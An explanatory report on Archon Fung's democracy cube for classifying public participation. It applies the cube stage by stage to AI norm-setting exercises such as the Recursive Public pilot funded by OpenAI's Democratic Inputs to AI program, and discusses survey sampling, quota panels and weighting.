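# The democracy cube: classifying public participation, with AI norm-setting exercises as worked cases

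## What the democracy cube is and the problem it was made for

The democracy cube is a framework for describing how members of the public take part in collective decisions. Archon Fung, who teaches public policy at Harvard University's Kennedy School of Government, proposed it in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006). Fung asks the same three questions about every participatory process: who takes part, how they communicate and make decisions, and what connects their conclusions to public action. The possible answers to each question lie along a line. The three lines form the edges of a cube, and each process has a position inside it.

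The democracy cube addresses the difficulty of comparing forms of public participation that differ in several ways at once. If a city council wants the public's help in deciding on a tram line, it could hold a public hearing, where officials explain the plan and anyone who attends can speak. It could convene a citizens' jury, a small panel of randomly selected residents who hear evidence and discuss the matter for several days. Or it could run an online vote and promise to abide by the result. The vote can draw in the most people and carries the most weight, but nobody has to read or discuss anything before voting. The jurors learn far more, but there are only a couple of dozen of them and the council can set aside their report. The hearing is open to all, though in practice, as Fung notes, open meetings tend to draw wealthier and better-educated people, along with those who have special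 interests or strong views. Ranking the three on a single scale of participation requires first deciding which of these differences matters.

### Arnstein's ladder

The most influential scale of that sort came from Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal program for run-down urban neighborhoods. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, took her examples from that program and from federal urban renewal and anti-poverty work. She defined citizen participation as "a categorical term for citizen power", meaning a redistribution of power toward people who had been shut out of politics and the economy. Her ladder therefore ranks participation by how much power citizens have over the end product.

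Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest, manipulation, officials seat people on advisory committees to win their support. On the next, therapy, officials treat participants' attitudes as the problem, as when public housing projects drew tenants into cleanup campaigns while evictions and segregation stayed off the agenda. Arnstein called both of these nonparticipation. The next three rungs, which she called degrees of tokenism, are informing, where officials give citizens facts but no way to respond; consultation, where officials ask for opinions but promise nothing; and placation, where a few poor residents get seats on a board that other people control.

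The top three rungs of the ladder give citizens real power. In a partnership, citizens and officials negotiate and share the decisions. Residents in Philadelphia won five of the eleven seats on a policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until their organization had reviewed it and settled its differences with the city. Under delegated power, citizens have the dominant say. A neighborhood corporation in New Haven, Connecticut, held eleven of twenty-one board seats and received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant. On the last rung, citizen control, residents run a program or institution themselves.

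Arnstein called her ladder a simplification and designed it to provoke. She recognized that the real world might have 150 rungs with blurrier edges, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless were the uniform blocs her drawing implied. Her article was still widely cited. In 2006, Fung counted 491 works that cited it, compared with 131 for Benjamin Barber's *Strong Democracy*, a well-known book on the same subject.

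### Two objections to the ladder

Fung still valued the ladder as a check on naive enthusiasm for participation, but he called it obsolete as a tool of analysis, for two reasons.

Fung's first complaint about the ladder is that it combines a measure of how much influence people have over a decision with a judgment that more influence is better. The amount of influence can be measured without deciding whether it should be greater. But the ladder's lower levels have names like "manipulation" and "tokenism", so moving up counts as an improvement. Fung argues that a consultative role sometimes suits the public better than full citizen control. He borrows the philosopher John Dewey's remark that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches. If that is why officials need the public, then people need only tell policy makers where the problems are, and don't have to make the decisions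 themselves.

One of Arnstein's own cases supports Fung's argument. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents, whom local storekeepers overcharged, needed consumer education. The residents explained that those storekeepers also gave credit and advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare check. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of the education program. Arnstein told the story approvingly, as a contrast to sham consultation, and wrote that inviting opinions can be a legitimate step. But her ladder classes consultation as tokenism even when, as in Denver, officials ask residents, learn that their plan is wrong and change it.

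Arnstein acknowledged that more citizen control could have drawbacks. She listed the arguments that it encourages separatism, costs more, lets new opportunists in, or gives people control without enough money to succeed, and said that nobody should take them lightly. Fung comes close to her view on the sort of case she cared most about. He argues that where those in charge systematically ignore the poor, putting the decision into citizens' hands works only if they get real authority, since officials in such settings typically ignore the recommendations of merely advisory bodies. The two differ on whether every setting resembles the American inner city of 1969. Fung thinks that many do not, which seems right.

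The second complaint is that the field has developed since 1969. Political theorists came to distinguish aggregative decision making, which counts the preferences people already have, from deliberative decision making, in which people exchange reasons and may change their minds. Practitioners worked out how to recruit participants by lot, run a good discussion, and design whole processes for civil disputes, regulation and lawmaking. A scale of power captures none of these developments. If the sponsors of a public hearing, a citizens' jury and a mailed questionnaire each promise only to consider what they hear, all three belong on the consultation rung, although taking part in each is a very different experience.

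Arnstein had run into the missing distinction. She describes surveys that "documented" a wish among poor housewives for tot-lots, small playgrounds for young children. Most of the women answered without knowing their options, and she suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free prepaid health insurance was a possibility. Greater power would not have solved this problem of uninformed preferences, because a government that followed the survey results exactly would have given the women playgrounds and no insurance.

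### The three questions

In place of one scale Fung uses three, and he keeps them apart. The questions, with the names that go with them from here on, are these:

- Who is eligible to take part, and how do eligible people become participants? (*participant selection*, eight positions)
- What do participants do with one another, from listening to reaching a joint decision? (*mode of communication and decision*, six positions)
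- How do their conclusions connect with what the authorities, or the participants themselves, then do? (*authority*, five positions)

The positions run from most exclusive to most inclusive on the first axis, from least to most intensive on the second, and from least to most authority on the third. Intensity means roughly the investment, knowledge and commitment that a process demands of its participants. A *placement* is the position of one process, or one stage of it, on each of the three axes, since Fung warns that real decisions often pass through several arenas. The positions combine in 240 ways, some of which make no practical sense. Fung also describes his categories of authority as idealized points on a spectrum, so a real case may fall between two of them.

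Fung illustrates the cube with two familiar arrangements, the typical public agency and the typical public hearing. In an agency, trained administrators are the only participants. They decide by technical expertise and have the authority to carry out their decisions. Anyone may attend a hearing. Most attendees listen, and a few state their preferences, hoping that officials will take them into account when they deliberate later, elsewhere. Fung places the two on nearly opposite sides of the cube.

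The agency and the hearing are further apart on some axes than on others. On participant selection, the agency sits at the most exclusive end and the hearing one step short of the most inclusive. On the mode of communication and decision, the agency is again at the far end, while the hearing covers the two positions at the near end, since most of the audience listens and the people at the microphone state their views. They are closer on authority, because a hearing gives advice, which is the middle of that axis. On the ladder, the hearing belongs on the consultation rung, but the agency has no place, because the ladder starts with fake participation and has no rung for arrangements without any participation. Fung deliberately included such arrangements in the cube because they are often the norm, and somebody choosing how to govern should be able to compare the alternatives with them.

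Separate axes also make it possible to say what a reform changes. A city that replaces its hearings with citizens' juries changes who comes and what they do there, but it may well leave authority where it was, with the jurors advising the same officials. In that case, the city's position on the ladder stays the same. Whether the change is worth having depends on what was wrong with the hearings.

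It is still easy to misread the cube as three ladders, each with the best position at the top. Fung calls direct authority a higher level of empowerment but "not necessarily more desirable" than sharing power with officials, and he doesn't suggest that the most inclusive or most intensive position is best either. A recent article, *Online participation: A three-dimensional approach to study digital political platforms*, lists Arnstein and Fung among the "ladders or models" that measure degrees of participation and impact, which is a fair description of the authority axis taken alone.

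### Participation as a remedy

The cube rests on Fung's assumption that the main reason to want more public participation is a deficiency in the people who have the authority to decide, usually elected representatives or administrators. They may lack knowledge, competence, public purpose, resources, or the respect needed for people to comply and cooperate. Participation is worth adding where it can correct the deficiency, so the right design depends on what is lacking, and participation works alongside representation and expertise without having to replace them. Fung sorts the deficiencies into illegitimacy, injustice and ineffectiveness, and argues that no single design can remedy all three at once.

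Many people also value participation for intrinsic reasons, which do not depend on its results. They hold that citizens are entitled to a share in decisions that bind them, or that taking part is good for people in its own right, and they would hold this even if officials were wise, honest and widely trusted. Fung sets these reasons aside in a note, saying that his article relies on the consequences of participation for governance and does not assess the intrinsic case. He does not argue against it.

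The choice probably matters very little to someone who only wants to use the cube to describe a process. A person who believes in a right to participate and a person who cares only about good policy can agree that a hearing was open to all, that most people listened, and that the officials promised only to take note. They will disagree when they judge the hearing, because the first may think that a purely advisory process wrongs its participants even when the policy turns out well, while the second will be satisfied if the advice improves the policy. Arnstein treats participation as power by definition, so she would object even to the description, and say that a process with no transfer of power was only a ritual.

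### From eight design choices to three axes

Fung did not start with three dimensions. Fung (2003), in *Recipes for Public Spheres*, wrote for an imagined organizer with some money or some state power who wants to improve public debate by creating what he calls a *mini-public*. The term follows the political theorist Robert Dahl, and Fung uses it broadly, for any body of citizens that somebody convenes to discuss or decide a public matter. (Other writers keep it for randomly selected bodies, which can cause confusion when one reads across the literature.) The organizer has eight choices to make:

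- the purpose or vision of the mini-public
- how people come to participate
- the subject of discussion
- the style of deliberation
- how often the body meets
- how much the participants have at stake
- whether the results influence public decisions
- whether the participants go on to monitor what officials do

Three of the eight correspond to the later axes: how people come to participate, the style of deliberation, and the influence of the results. The other five have no axis of their own, so a panel that meets once can have the same placement as one that meets every month for a decade.

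Fung had already resisted the idea that "more is better" in 2003. He called the intuition that more frequent meetings are better incorrect, since how often a body meets should follow from its purpose. He also wrote that many mini-publics should have no power. If the participants have no legitimate claim to a voice in the decision, empowering them amounts to private capture, and if they deliberate badly, empowering them can make public decisions worse.

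Fung seems to have moved to three dimensions in 2005. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a conference talk from April of that year with "Toward Three Dimensional Democratic Governance" in its title, and one from June called "Varieties of Participation in Democratic Governance", nearly the title of the article. *Public Administration Review*, which published the article, later chose it as one of its 75 most influential and asked him to look back on it for the journal's seventy-fifth anniversary.

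In *Putting the Public Back into Governance*, Fung (2015) took stock of two decades of experiments and found, among other things, that the effect of participation on legitimacy was still unclear. He also restated the purpose of the cube with an analogy from mathematics. A function has a domain, which is its set of inputs, and a range, which is its set of outputs. For Fung the three axes are the domain, the independent variables that the designer of a process sets in the hope of getting better results. The results, such as a more just budget or a policy that people accept, belong to the range and do not appear on the cube. He seems a little warmer than in 2006 toward valuing participation for its own sake, writing that it is not only good in itself, though he moves on at once to its use as a means. He observed that the public hearing, the form against which he had devised the cube, was still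 dominant despite considerable growth in other forms, citing a count of about 1,500 participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's money.

### Public input on how AI systems behave

Since 2023, a few AI developers have begun to use some of the same methods to consider how language models, the systems behind chatbots, should behave. A developer has to decide many things, such as when the model should refuse a request, how it should handle a contested political question, and whose instructions take priority when the user and the company disagree. Some developers write down their answers. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification, or Model Spec. Each company uses its document to train or evaluate its models.

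A written rule has no effect on a model until training makes the model follow it to some degree. Developers first train a model to predict a very large amount of text, then train it further on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. With a constitution, a model can supply many of those judgments by comparing two answers and picking the one that better fits a principle from the document. Further training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The resulting model follows the document on the whole but not in every instance, which is one reason developers also test models against such documents.

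The people who write these documents are company employees. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists several early attempts to involve others: Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, an OpenAI grant program called Democratic Inputs to AI, Meta's Community Forums and Google DeepMind's STELA project. A process that asks members of the public how AI systems should behave is a *norm-setting exercise*, and the company, government or group that commissions it and receives the result is its *sponsor*. Two methods recur in this report. In a Polis round, people use the open-source software Polis to submit short statements on a question and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues invented, organizers survey a random sample of people before and after they read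 balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts.

Fung had in mind elected or appointed officials and a public bound by their decisions, so his premise needs some adapting to fit a company. Nobody elected the staff of an AI developer, but one can ask of them, as of officials, what they lack that the public could supply. They may know little about what people in other places and occupations find acceptable from a machine. Their commercial interests can conflict with a public purpose. And the people who live with the results may see no reason to defer to them. Ovadya and colleagues stress this last point, arguing that democratic processes can bring a company legitimacy and public buy-in on controversial decisions, at a lower cost than reacting to regulation or losing the public's trust. Theirs is a position paper, and they give no measurements to support the claim about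 cost. One difference from Fung's town halls is that a company that asks the public for rules can usually ignore or rewrite them afterwards, unless it has bound itself in advance.

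## Dividing a process into stages before classifying it

Classifying a process may require dividing it into stages first, because, as Fung notes, real decisions often occupy several points on the cube. One of his examples is administrative rulemaking. Regulators writing detailed rules sometimes hear comments on a proposal from interested people and organizations at a public hearing, and at other times decide by themselves. These two stages belong on nearly opposite sides of the cube. His other example is a complex urban development project, where the outcome results from interactions among planning agencies, negotiating stakeholders, neighborhood councils and public hearings.

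It is better to classify each stage separately than to average their points in the cube. The midpoint between an open hearing and an expert agency is roughly a body of unpaid local people who bargain with one another and govern jointly with officials. That describes a school council fairly well, but nothing like it happens in rulemaking.

### The decision and its stages

The first step is to name the decision at stake, such as whether a chatbot may give different answers about women's rights in different countries. Someone at the company that runs the chatbot has to make that decision. "How should AI behave?" is too broad, because nobody ever decides it. Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, argue that public involvement needs clear targets, meaning particular models, standards, regulations or deployments that the public's input could change. Classification needs a target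 too, because a process can't be placed on the authority axis without a specific action for the public to have authority over. The same company can also treat decisions differently. As Ovadya and colleagues point out, it might give the public more power over its model specification than over the release of a new model.

In a norm-setting exercise, the decision usually passes through eight stages:

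1. Choosing the question. The sponsor normally does this, or the organizers it pays. The evidence is the call for proposals or the contract. Its date shows whether the wording existed before any participant saw it.
2. Writing the briefing material or the seed statements, which organizers put into Polis so that early visitors have something to vote on. The texts themselves are the evidence, along with any list of the people who reviewed them.
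3. Recruiting. The organizers or a survey company do this. One needs both the method of invitation and a profile of the people who came.
4. Taking part. Members of the public act here, and often only here. Look for counts of how many voted, wrote or spoke, and for the rules of the platform or meeting.
5. Moderating. The organizers' staff do this while the public is taking part. A log of the statements they rejected, with reasons, settles what they did.
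6. Turning the results into rules. Researchers or the sponsor's staff do this, sometimes with the help of a language model. The best evidence is the raw results and the finished rules side by side.
7. Training or testing a model. This is the developer's work, and the evidence is a technical account of which rules it used, with tests of how the model then behaved.
8. Deciding on release. The company's managers decide, and outsiders can seldom watch. A published commitment about which test results would stop a release is probably the best evidence one can hope for.

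The sixth and seventh stages are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec, and adopted some changes where the two disagreed. This is evidence that public input reached the written rules, but not that it reached the models. When OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

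At most of these stages no member of the public is present. The cube can still describe them, since company staff who act alone have the same placement as Fung's typical agency. (They aren't civil servants, but no other position is closer.)

### The Recursive Public pilot

A pilot called Recursive Public shows how much the stages of one exercise can differ. It came out of a grant program that OpenAI's nonprofit organization launched in May 2023, offering ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), listed eight policy questions, such as when an AI assistant may give medical advice, and teams could choose from these or add their own. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by October 20. OpenAI restricted the program to questions about model behavior because it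 could test the answers by changing a model and comparing the versions. It said that the results were not, for the time being, meant to bind it, and that the answers mattered less than better processes for reaching them.

Nearly 1,000 applicants responded, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked the ten winners, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One grant went to a team from Chatham House, a London think tank; the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization in the US and the UK; and vTaiwan, a civil society community that has run public consultations on Taiwanese law since 2014. A typical vTaiwan consultation moves from an online round on Polis to a discussion among key stakeholders, and Taiwan's parliament makes the final decision. The team wanted to adapt this method to AI by holding a series of discussions, each using the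 results of the one before. They called this recursion and thought it was necessary because AI changes too fast for a single consultation to stay current.

*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team recruited an international group of 528 people, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212, a little over a thousand in all. It also says that "700+" people took part in the digital consultations, and doesn't reconcile the two figures. The team asked the international group an open question about what should be top of the agenda as humanity develops AI. The youth and Taiwanese groups each did what the team called a deep dive into one question: which principles should guide AI on topics that involve both human rights and local cultural or legal differences, and should its answers depend on where people use it? All three groups used Polis, and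 about 40 people in Taiwan also met face to face.

The open question produced far more agreement than the narrow one. In the agenda-setting round, at least 70 percent of voters agreed on 307 of the 389 statements. In the deep dives, agreement reached that level on 43 of 75 statements in Taiwan, and on only 2 of the 51 that the team counted in the youth round. The team suggests that consensus on broad questions about AI may break down when people face a narrower decision. This is another reason to name the decision before classifying anything, since people can agree on priorities without agreeing on what a chatbot should say.

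#### Choosing the question

The team wanted participants to have power over the agenda, and its outline moves contentious matters from the first round into a deep dive. But the question in the deep dives came almost word for word from OpenAI's list, and vTaiwan and Chatham House had already identified it in their grant proposal as the question "proposed by the OpenAI team". OpenAI's staff wrote the question and the team selected it, so the first-round participants can't have put it on the agenda. The team also recognized that it would need a longer project to test whether one discussion could feed into the next.

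#### Recruiting and moderating

The team found the international group through a website, social media, newsletters and professional contacts. Its members came from 52 countries, but 52 percent were from the UK, 52 percent worked in or around AI, and about 65 percent were men. The team recruited the youth group through a Chatham House network. In Taiwan, it used existing networks, social media and direct approaches to key stakeholders.

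The team defended its unrepresentative group by explaining that vTaiwan tries to include the relevant groups, as it did with taxi drivers, Uber drivers, riders and policymakers, rather than mirror the population. The proposal added that newcomers often lack the skills to participate well in a short project. However, OpenAI had defined a democratic process as one involving "a broadly representative group of people", so the pilot departed from its sponsor's definition at this stage. This could have affected the results, since OpenAI later reported that some grant teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI.

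The organizers wrote the seed statements themselves and, with help from experts, prepared a learning resource for a deep dive. They could remove comments that were harmful, unrelated, aimed at particular people or likely to derail the conversation, and they logged every removal.

#### From votes to summaries

The pilot produced summaries for OpenAI and other audiences, not a finished set of rules. For the agenda-setting round, the team first discarded statements with too few votes or too much division, which cut 389 to 250. They then used Talk to the City, software from the AI Objectives Institute in which language models extract arguments from comments and other algorithms group similar arguments. Polis, by contrast, ignores the wording and groups people who vote alike. An analyst interpreted the groups by hand, and Devine and colleagues concede that other analysts could legitimately have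 read them differently.

For the youth round, the team also gave the data to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude sorted the statements into three themes and, because the prompt asked for them, suggested ways forward, such as ethical principles anchored in international human rights law. The team reports that Claude's summary closely matched the human one, but its vote totals look wrong. No theme has more than 104 disagree votes, though one statement, that ChatGPT should answer differently about women's rights depending on the country, received 207. The themes cover 54 statements, the same number that had received at least ten votes, so it is hard to see how that statement could have been left out. The team does not explain the mismatch. The voting itself may have been sound, but the totals would need checking before the summary could be treated as the opinion of 327 young people.

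#### What happened to the results

The team sent its results to OpenAI, gave them back to the participants and published them. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot lacked a decision-making end point like the one parliament provides for vTaiwan, and they recommend a follow-up built around one concrete company decision. Neither they nor OpenAI, in its January 2024 account, report training a model on the results. OpenAI said then that it was forming a "Collective Alignment" team to bring public input into its models. The changes it made to the Model Spec in 2025 came from a separate survey, so they are not evidence that the pilot's participants had any effect.

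The stages of the deep dives then have these placements:

| Stage | Who acted | Participant selection | Communication and decision | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | OpenAI's staff, then the team | Experts | Expertise | Direct |
| Writing material, recruiting, moderating | The team, with some outside experts | Experts | Expertise | Direct |
| Adding statements on Polis | Participants | Self-selected, partly through networks | Expressing preferences | Shared with the moderators |
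| Voting on Polis | Participants | Self-selected, partly through networks | Expressing preferences | Advice |
| Meeting in Taiwan | About 40 people | Self-selected, with invited stakeholders | Developing preferences | Advice |
| Summarizing the results | Analysts, using language models | Experts | Expertise | Advice |
| Training and release | OpenAI | Experts | Expertise | Direct |

Some of these entries are debatable. Polis arguably combines votes into a collective result, which would move the voting row up the second axis. The people who met in Taiwan recorded points of agreement (most thought AI companies should not determine whether an output is biased) and disagreement (who should have the final say instead), but Devine and colleagues do not describe a joint decision. "Advice" may also overstate the participants' influence, since OpenAI had promised only to fund the experiment and publish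 the findings.

### What a single point hides

Participants in the pilot could put their own statements in front of everyone else, subject only to light moderation. The team describes this as handing over some power to set the agenda, which is true of the list of statements but not of the whole process, because OpenAI's staff had written the deep-dive question beforehand and could ignore the answers. Anyone who had to give the pilot a single point would probably choose one of the rows in which the public appears. The most flattering is the row for adding statements, but using it for the whole process would imply that a thousand people set the agenda for OpenAI. Using the last row instead would wrongly imply that the public did nothing.

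The same mistake would be easier to make with a scheme that gave the public real power. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would choose three AI constitutions, with federal contracts going only to models that follow one of them. Classified as a single point, this looks like random selection with direct authority. But the council would have direct authority only over choosing among the documents, not over drafting them, which would be done by AI labs, research organizations and petitioners with at least 100,000 signatures. The council would choose after a three-month briefing compiled by experts from government and industry, and labs could refuse all three constitutions if they gave up the contracts.

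Dividing a process into stages also helps to sort out criticism of it. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext (DemNext), an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, has raised three objections to public input exercises run by AI labs, summarized in DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. The labs keep control of the agenda, the public's power is only advisory, and the processes fall short of established standards, for instance by using narrow samples and meeting only online. All three objections apply to at least part of the Recursive Public pilot, but they need different fixes. A random sample, for example, would have improved the recruiting, but OpenAI would still have set the question.

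### A recording sheet

The teams in OpenAI's program documented their work in "process cards" and "run reports", and Ovadya and colleagues offer their own form, the *Democratic System Card Template*. The template groups its questions by qualities such as representation and deliberation, which suits an overall assessment. A table with one row for each stage is more convenient for the cube.

Each sheet should cover one decision and one round, with the dates, because several grant teams found that public opinion could change from day to day. Each row should list who acted and then their three positions, or "no evidence" if the organizers published nothing about that stage. Rows should be added where a stage had several parts or where the process included a stage that isn't on the list. For example, Collective Dialogues, another of OpenAI's grant teams, tried a final vote on the finished policy,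 which would need a row after the sixth.

Decision at stake: ____________

Sponsor and organizers: ____________

Round and dates: ____________

| Stage | Who acted | Participant selection | Communication and decision | Authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing the question | | | | | |
| 2. Writing briefing material or seed statements | | | | | |
| 3. Recruiting | | | | | |
| 4. Taking part | | | | | |
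| 5. Moderating | | | | | |
| 6. Turning results into rules | | | | | |
| 7. Training or testing the model | | | | | |
| 8. Deciding on release | | | | | |

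## Classifying who takes part

The first axis of the cube is participant selection, and Fung asks whether the participants resemble the population concerned, whether any important interest is missing, whether the participants know enough to judge well, and whether they answer to the people who did not take part. A position on the axis shows which of these questions to examine, though it doesn't answer them. City councilors, for example, may not resemble the voters they answer to, and jurors drawn by lot don't answer to the voters, though they may resemble them.

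### Fung's eight methods

The eight positions, starting with the most exclusive, are these:

1. Expert administrators. The state hires these people for their training. An example is the staff of a food safety agency who set limits on pesticide residues.
2. Elected representatives. These are professional politicians who win competitive elections, such as the members of a city council.
3. Professional stakeholders. These are often paid representatives of organized interests, who sit down with public officials. In a regulatory negotiation, for instance, an industry's lawyer and an environmental group's scientist might work out a draft rule with the agency.
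4. Lay stakeholders. These are unpaid people who care a great deal about some public matter and give their time to it on behalf of others with similar interests. Many school councils and neighborhood association boards consist of such people.
5. Random selection. Organizers draw participants by lot from the population, as for a citizens' jury or a deliberative poll.
6. Open to all, with targeted recruitment. Anyone may come, but the organizers make a special effort to bring in people who usually don't, for example by sending community organizers to publicize a meeting in low-income neighborhoods.
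7. Open to all, with self-selection. Anyone may come, and whoever turns up takes part, as at a public hearing.
8. The diffuse public sphere. This is everybody who discusses the matter in the news media, in associations or in conversation, without anyone having convened them.

Administrators and elected representatives belong to the state, and the diffuse public sphere is the public at large. Somebody who wants to convene a mini-public can choose from the five methods in between.

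The formal admission rule doesn't always determine a process's position on the participant axis. In 1994, Chicago's police department began to hold open meetings between officers and residents in each of the city's 280 police beats. Anyone could attend, which is self-selection under the formal rule. On most beats, though, a few residents gave many hours a month and learned how the police and the courts worked, and Fung classes them as lay stakeholders. When the rule and the practice differ, it is sensible to record both.

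### Who comes when anyone may come

The great majority of participatory processes are open to all, so they share the bias that Fung notes in public hearings toward wealthier, better-educated and more opinionated people. Some people can more easily spare an evening for a meeting, and attending seems more worthwhile to people who already have strong opinions.

Fung's two remedies are targeted recruitment and random selection. Organizers can recruit actively, for example by knocking on doors, or rely on what he calls structural incentives, where the subject attracts people who ordinarily stay away from politics. Residents of Chicago's poor neighborhoods attended the police meetings at higher rates than residents of wealthy ones because crime troubled them more. Fung explains the high turnout of poor people in Porto Alegre's participatory budget the same way. But a process with targeted recruitment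 is still open, so an organized group can pack it. Fung's example is senior citizens at a discussion of Social Security, the US public pension program.

Fung calls random selection the best guarantee that participants will resemble the population in traits such as age and income. Strong views don't improve anyone's chance of being invited, but they may well affect who accepts. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) explains that random samples usually describe a population more accurately than other samples, but are biased when people's reasons for not responding are related to what the survey measures. If people who distrust technology also tend to ignore invitations to discuss AI, random selection will do little to make the participants representative.

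If 24 jurors are drawn at random, a minority that makes up a tenth of the population will be missing entirely about 8 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 24). Organizers of small panels therefore often draw by lot within categories such as age and region, which still counts as random selection.

### Working out the position

Five facts about the recruitment are usually enough to place a stage on this axis.

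1. The population. Write down whom the process claims to speak for. The claim is often loose. In an opinion piece on public input into AI, Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, moves between Americans, the people affected by the technology, and "people around the world", and each of these would need a different sample.
2. The list. Find out where the names came from. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, starts with a list of all US home addresses, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) on threats to polling. Other companies start with a list of people who signed up to take surveys.
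3. The invitation. Either the organizers picked the people or the people picked the process. Pew draws addresses by lot and writes to them, and nobody can volunteer. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, workers select themselves twice, as *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality* points out. They first join the site and then find the survey among the tasks on offer.
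4. The filters. These include quotas, language requirements and checks for careless or fraudulent answers. Filters can do harm. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested what would happen to a Pew survey of 11,114 people if he kept only those he could match to a commercial file of registered voters. The filter removed 64 percent of the sample and slightly increased the error, because most of the people it removed were genuine respondents, such as those who preferred not to give their name and address.
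5. The dropouts. Compare the people who accepted with the people who finished. In the comparison of health surveys, 82 percent of the members of a randomly recruited panel answered a follow-up after six months, while only 55 percent of MTurk workers answered one after three.

It then helps to ask whether someone who had heard of the process and badly wanted to take part could have got in. If so, the process was open, and the only remaining question is whether the organizers tried to bring in other people. If that person could have got in only by being drawn at random, the position is random selection. Some cases are mixed. Many citizens' assemblies send letters to thousands of random households and then draw members by lot from those who reply. This is closest to random selection, but the share of households that replied also belongs on the recording sheet.

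### Paid panels filled to quotas

Many organizers buy their participants from a survey company, a method missing from Fung's list. The company keeps a panel, a large pool of people who have registered to answer surveys for small rewards. The organizer orders, say, 1,000 people, with a quota for each gender, age group, level of education and region, and the company admits people until every quota is full. *The Values in Crisis Project*, a study of Germany and the United Kingdom, recruited this way and used national statistics to set its quotas. It acknowledges that such samples are unavoidably biased toward people who are online, can use a computer, want the rewards and like surveys.

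One can argue for coding such a panel as random selection. It resembles the population in the traits that have quotas, and Fung gives resemblance as the reason for using a lottery. People generally join to answer surveys of all kinds, so a pressure group would find it harder to pack a panel than a town meeting. And Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's head of survey methods, says in the organization's Q&A that opt-in and random polls may give similar results on a question such as approval of the president, if the aim is only to measure the opinion of all adults.

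The argument against opt-in samples is that nobody knows how likely any given person was to be selected. The usual margins of error assume that everyone in the population had a known chance of selection, above zero, and a person who has never heard of the panel had none. Quotas don't solve this, because they fix the number of women over 60, for example, but not which women over 60 sign up to take surveys for money. Kennedy adds that opt-in polls have produced wrong results for young adults and for fairly rare beliefs and behaviors, including support for political violence. This is a serious concern for an exercise meant to find out what a small minority needs from a chatbot.

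The panel is not simply open to self-selection, because its quotas can hold places for people without a degree and limit the number of retired engineers, which a public hearing cannot do. Still, Jost (2026) calls commercial panels "convenience samples by design" and treats who ends up in them as the most basic concern.

A paid quota panel seems to fit best under "open with targeted recruitment". The quotas reserve places for people who would otherwise be scarce, and the payment gives them a reason to take part other than strong opinions. The fit is imperfect because Fung's organizers never turned anyone away, as quota panels do, so the entry should read something like "open, targeted (paid quota panel)". The same classification applies if a company draws 1,000 names by lot from its own panel, because the lottery makes the sample representative only of that panel. A paid panel without quotas,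 like the one in Mercer's survey, belongs under self-selection.

### What weighting can repair

Organizers often weight the answers afterwards, so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. In an invented example, 1,000 people take part and 60 percent of them are under 40, compared with 40 percent of the population. The analyst gives each younger participant a weight of 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.667, and each older participant a weight of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The 600 younger people then count as 400, and the 400 older people count as 600. If 70 percent of the younger group and 50 percent of the older group want a chatbot to refuse a certain request, support for refusal is 62 percent before weighting and 58 percent after.

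The weighting has a price, because the answers of the older group now count for more than their numbers justify. Statisticians express it as an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (600 × 0.667² + 400 × 1.5²) ≈ 857

If the participants were otherwise like a random sample, the weighted result is about as precise as one from 857 people drawn at random. Weighting widens the margin of error only slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percentage points.

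The condition matters much more. Suppose that 20 percent of people in each age group hold strong views about chatbots, and that they are three times as likely as others to join. They will make up about 43 percent of the participants. If 90 percent of them and 40 percent of everyone else favor some rule, support is 50 percent in the population but 61 percent in the exercise. Weighting by age does not change this result, because the exercise overstates support by the same amount in both age groups. To correct it, the analyst would need to know what share of the population holds strong views about chatbots. No census records that, so finding out would require a random survey.

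Real samples behave similarly. *Health estimate differences between six independent web surveys* compares random and opt-in samples that answered the same questions. Before weighting, some estimates from the opt-in samples differed significantly from those of the two random samples. After weighting by standard demographics, about 36 percent of the differences from one random sample and 50 percent of those from the other remained significant. Langer Research (2026), a polling firm, lists eight studies finding that statistically adjusting opt-in samples does not consistently improve their accuracy.

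### False and automated answers

Paid panels also attract what Pew calls bogus respondents, people who make no effort to answer truthfully and try to finish quickly for the reward. To find them, Mercer included questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 percent said they used a social media platform he had made up. In all, 18 percent failed at least one of four such questions. A commercial screening service flagged nearly half of the same sample, and Mercer writes that there is no direct way to know how many bogus respondents either method caught.

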